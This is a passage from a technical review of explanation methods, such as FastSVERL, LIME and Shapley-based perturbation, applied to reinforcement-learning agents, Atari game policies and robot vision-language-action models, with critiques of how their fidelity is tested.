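Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by training neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain behaviour or predictions. The first estimates v(S). Its input is a state with each hidden feature replaced by a value outside the normal range, and its training target is the original policy's action probability or the predicted return. States that differ only in their hidden features give the network the same input, so it learns the average of their targets, which is v(S). The second network learns the Shapley values from these estimates, using the same kind of weighted regression as KernelSHAP. Once trained, it computes the Shapley values for a new state in a single step. Explaining outcomes requires a further network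 that estimates the return when the policy lacks certain features in one state.

They first tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, for which they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error for outcomes fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.1 in the return, or a tenth of the penalty for one guess. Errors in the first networks carried over into the final attributions. The errors for behaviour and prediction were also low in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

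In larger versions, the exact values were out of reach, so Beechey and Şimşek could only check whether training settled down.

| Features | States, at least | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

These figures are for behaviour. The amount of training hardly grew with the size of the game, which is encouraging for robots with many sensors. But as Beechey and Şimşek point out, a low training error in the second network shows only that it explains the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. The background-data experiment had the same limitation, since SHAP converged to its own reference values.

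Another version omits the first network and replaces each estimate of v(S) with the policy's output for one recorded state, drawn at random from those that match the known features. In the small game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and was as accurate as training with exact values. For outcomes, it saved little time, because estimating the returns took most of the computation.

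All of these tests used games and grid worlds with a limited number of states. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but they call continuous states a key challenge because recorded data cover them thinly. For Hopper, almost no two recorded states would have exactly the same torso angle, so the version without the first network would have no matching states to draw from. It would have to use near matches or a learned model of which states occur together. Its attributions would then depend on how near a match must be or how accurate the model is.

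## LIME applied to policies that act on images

The simulated walking robots had at most 27 observations, each with a clear meaning, such as the angle of the torso. A policy that acts on images receives thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone, so LIME explains it in terms of superpixels. There is little evidence on how well this works. Saulières found 13 works that explain an agent's actions with SHAP but only three that use LIME. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested LIME and four other methods in detail, but on policies that play video games.

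### From pixels to superpixels

LIME first divides the image into patches called superpixels, often with SLIC, the algorithm that segmented the path planner's cost map. SLIC adapts k-means clustering to group pixels by colour and position, which produces patches of roughly equal size (*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, 2025). LIME then blackens random combinations of patches and fits its linear model to the policy's output for the action the policy chose on the intact image.

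Huber and colleagues trained four deep Q-network agents to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each agent estimates the future reward of every action (its q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate. LIME's coefficients therefore describe a predicted reward, not the reason for the choice. Suppose the q-values are 10 for left and 9 for right, and hiding the score display lowers them to 6 and 5. LIME attributes 4 points of the q-value for left to the display, although the agent moves left either way.

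In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, all the methods except SARFA regularly highlighted the game's score. SARFA, which counts only changes specific to the chosen action, did not highlight it in any of them.

### Objects smaller than a superpixel

The game images have about 7,000 pixels, so each of 200 patches covers about 35. A ball of four pixels shares its patch with about 31 pixels of background, and LIME assigns one coefficient to all of them. If an enemy and a bonus fall in the same patch, their effects can cancel, as the effects of lidar points in the same cluster can.

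The real-world size of a patch depends on its distance from the robot's camera. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image covers 60 degrees. With 200 patches, each is about 16 pixels across, which corresponds to 8 cm at 1 metre and 82 cm at 10 metres. LIME could not single out a 2 cm bolt on a workbench or, at 10 metres, reliably separate a person from the wall behind. SLIC follows differences in colour, so it might give a person a separate patch if they wear a bright jacket, but might not if they wear grey against a grey wall.

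### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer after another with random values, starting at the output, and computed a new map after each step. They did this for 1,000 states of each game and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

LIME's maps changed considerably as measured by rank correlation and structural similarity, but stayed very similar on the third measure, which compares the edges in the maps. Huber and colleagues convincingly attribute this to how LIME computes its superpixels. It uses the image and not the network, so the borders between superpixels stay in place whatever the network's weights are.

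The test did expose a fault in another method, Noise Sensitivity, from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Noise Sensitivity blurs one spot of the image at a time and measures the combined change in the outputs for all actions. Its maps changed little when the output layer was random, even though that layer determines the action. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the layer's weights.

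Passing this test is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that returned random numbers would pass it too. LIME's random sampling also changes its maps from run to run, so some of the measured change might have occurred with the network intact. Huber and colleagues do not report repeated LIME runs on the intact network, which would have shown how much the maps vary from sampling alone.

### Restoring pixels in order of importance

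The second test starts with a fully hidden image and restores 84 pixels at a time, the most important first. If the explanation is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues hid the pixels with either black or random noise. They measured the q-value relative to its value on the intact image, and the advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. The table compares LIME, using SLIC, with a random order of pixels.

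| Game | Output | LIME, black | Random order, black | LIME, noise | Random order, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | q-value | 2.47 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| | Advantage | 0.67 | 0.06 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | q-value | 6.12 | 2.13 | −0.53 | −2.21 |
| | Advantage | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | q-value | 3.25 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| | Advantage | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
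| Space Invaders | q-value | 1.11 | 0.56 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
| | Advantage | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

LIME beat the random order in all eight comparisons when patches were replaced with black, but did worse than random in five when they were replaced with noise. LIME also blackens patches when it fits its surrogate, so the test with black largely repeats the conditions of the fit.

Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one small square at a time, shows the same effect even more clearly. On Pac-Man's q-values, the version with black squares scored 3.08 when the test used black and 0.54 when it used noise. The version with grey squares scored 0.32 with black and 2.98 with noise. The agent was the same throughout, so these scores don't show that either version found the pixels that matter regardless of what replaces them.

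The highest scores are also suspiciously large. If the q-value rose steadily from zero to its original level, the area would be 0.5, which is about what the random order scored with black in three of the games. LIME's 6.12 on Breakout means the partly restored images had, on average, several times the q-value of the complete image. Either the network overestimates the q-values of images with large black areas, or a few states with q-values near zero inflated the ratio. The standard deviation of 9.7 is consistent with both explanations. Neither explanation would make the score evidence of fidelity, even though LIME did best relative to the other methods on this game.

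### Run time

Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the image for LIME and chose the settings that scored best on the restoration test while taking at most three seconds per map.

| Segmentation | Altered images | Time per map | Longest time with any settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 2,000 | 2.08 s | 3.87 s |
| Quickshift | 1,500 | 2.75 s | 12.50 s |
| Felzenszwalb | 1,000 | 1.71 s | 33.64 s |

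LIME was the slowest of the five methods overall, mainly when the patches were small and numerous, but smaller patches gave better results. Quickshift's best settings scored 6.24 on the combined restoration test but took 11.4 seconds, while the best settings within the time limit scored 4.23. Even if LIME took only two seconds to compute a map, a robot that makes 20 decisions a second would make about 40 more in that time.

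### From game screens to a robot's camera

LIME performs the same calculation on any image network, so its explanations of robot policies will also depend on patch size, replacement colour and the chosen output. The scores from Atari agents will not carry over to robots, because the images and actions differ. Most Atari games have a nearly black background, so blackening a patch removes an object cleanly. In a camera image, it leaves a black patch that a policy might treat as a shadow or an obstacle. A robot arm also needs several continuous actions at once, each with its own explanation, whereas the Atari agents pick one action from a short list.

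In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested LIME on five video games and on simulated motorway driving, which is somewhat closer to robot control. When they showed the driving agent only the regions that LIME highlighted, it chose its original action in 77.8% of states, the lowest of the six methods they compared. Their own method, VisionMask, reached 98.1%, but they had trained it to produce regions that preserve the action. When they removed or restored pixels in order of importance, the methods scored almost the same on the driving task.

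LIME also had the worst input stability in all six environments. Zuo and colleagues measured this as the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the image. LIME scored 52.7 on the driving task, while no other method exceeded 1.5. One likely cause is that they used LIME's explanation as a binary mask, in which a slight change in a coefficient can switch a whole superpixel on or off. They also found LIME's superpixels too large to pick out the relevant objects in their examples.

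Policies that remember earlier observations need a different test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, studied agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. Erasing "living room" from the instruction at the second step may have no effect, because the agent already read it at the first. They therefore erased the words from the start and forced the agent along its original route until the decision being explained. They tested attention and gradient methods, not LIME or SHAP, but blackening only the current camera image would fail for the same reason.

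### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that applied LIME to such a model, but two studies from 2026 used related methods.

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid random regions of the images given to the model π0.5. They measured a region's importance as the average squared change in the action over the altered images in which that region was hidden. The method uses the same kind of data as LIME but fits no surrogate, so there is no R² to report. Each explanation took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for the model to choose an action.

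The input stability test compared the maps before and after adding noise to irrelevant parts of the image. The cosine similarity was 0.995, but two maps can be almost that similar even when different regions determine the action. Suppose that only one of 768 regions affects the action, and that each altered image hides 30% of the regions. The decisive region scores 1, and every other region scores about 0.3, because 30% of the images that hide it also hide the decisive one. If a different region then became decisive, the old and new maps would still have a cosine similarity of 0.993.

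They measured fidelity as the correlation between the change in the map and the change in the action when they altered irrelevant regions. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for maps of the model's attention. This shows that the maps tend to change when the actions do, but not that the highlighted regions caused the actions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the robot succeeded less often on tasks where more of the most important regions lay in the background (correlation −0.77), so the maps are useful as a warning sign of failure. However, the tasks included both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and scatter the maps.

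In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) calculated Shapley values for whole inputs instead of image regions. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one feature. The inputs were two cameras, eight numbers describing the robot's state, and the instruction. They had the model, OpenVLA-OFT, attempt each task with different combinations of inputs replaced, so the values explain task success rather than a single movement. A task with five phases takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 attempts.

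The removal test replaced the one to five highest-ranked features and measured the drop in success. The restoration test kept only those features and replaced the rest.

| Ranking | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values on task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one feature at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

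This is the strongest evidence of fidelity for a perturbation method on such a model, although the tests measure the same outcome that the Shapley values divide among the features. In the removal test, the Shapley values had no clear advantage over replacing one feature at a time, which takes far fewer attempts. The low restoration scores show that five features are seldom enough for the robot to succeed.

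The rankings also stayed fairly similar when Kim and Park replaced the average image with grey, blur or noise, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. But a ranking of whole inputs can show only that the wrist camera mattered during the grasp, not which object in its view mattered.

### Policies with a known shortcut

The clearest test would use a policy deliberately trained to rely on an irrelevant signal, as the clearest test on image classifiers did. Such policies exist. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds icons that depend on the expert driver's action to the top of each frame in a driving simulator, so that a policy can learn to rely on the icons instead of the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) supplies the previous action as an extra input for the same purpose. The search found no test of LIME, SHAP or a similar method on the policies from either paper.

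*CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that learned a shortcut. The robot has to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. In the training data, a white background coincided with horizontal pulls. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, often pulling horizontally and dropping the upper book. The researchers traced the fault with influence functions, which identify the training examples behind a behaviour. Rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

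LIME might well have missed this shortcut. Suppose 60 of 200 superpixels show the white background, and the robot pulls horizontally whenever at least 21 of those 60 are visible. If LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, fewer than 21 of the 60 remain visible in only about 0.7% of the altered images. The action almost never changes, so all 60 superpixels receive coefficients close to zero. Hiding the whole background would change the action.

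*VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target objects, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in this way to check whether the regions highlighted by attention are needed for the action. *PerturBot* (2026) pairs an edit that should leave the robot's action unchanged with one that should change it by a known amount. For the bookshelf, an engineer could change the colour of the background and, separately, place a book on top of the target. A policy that ignored the camera would pass the first test but fail the second.
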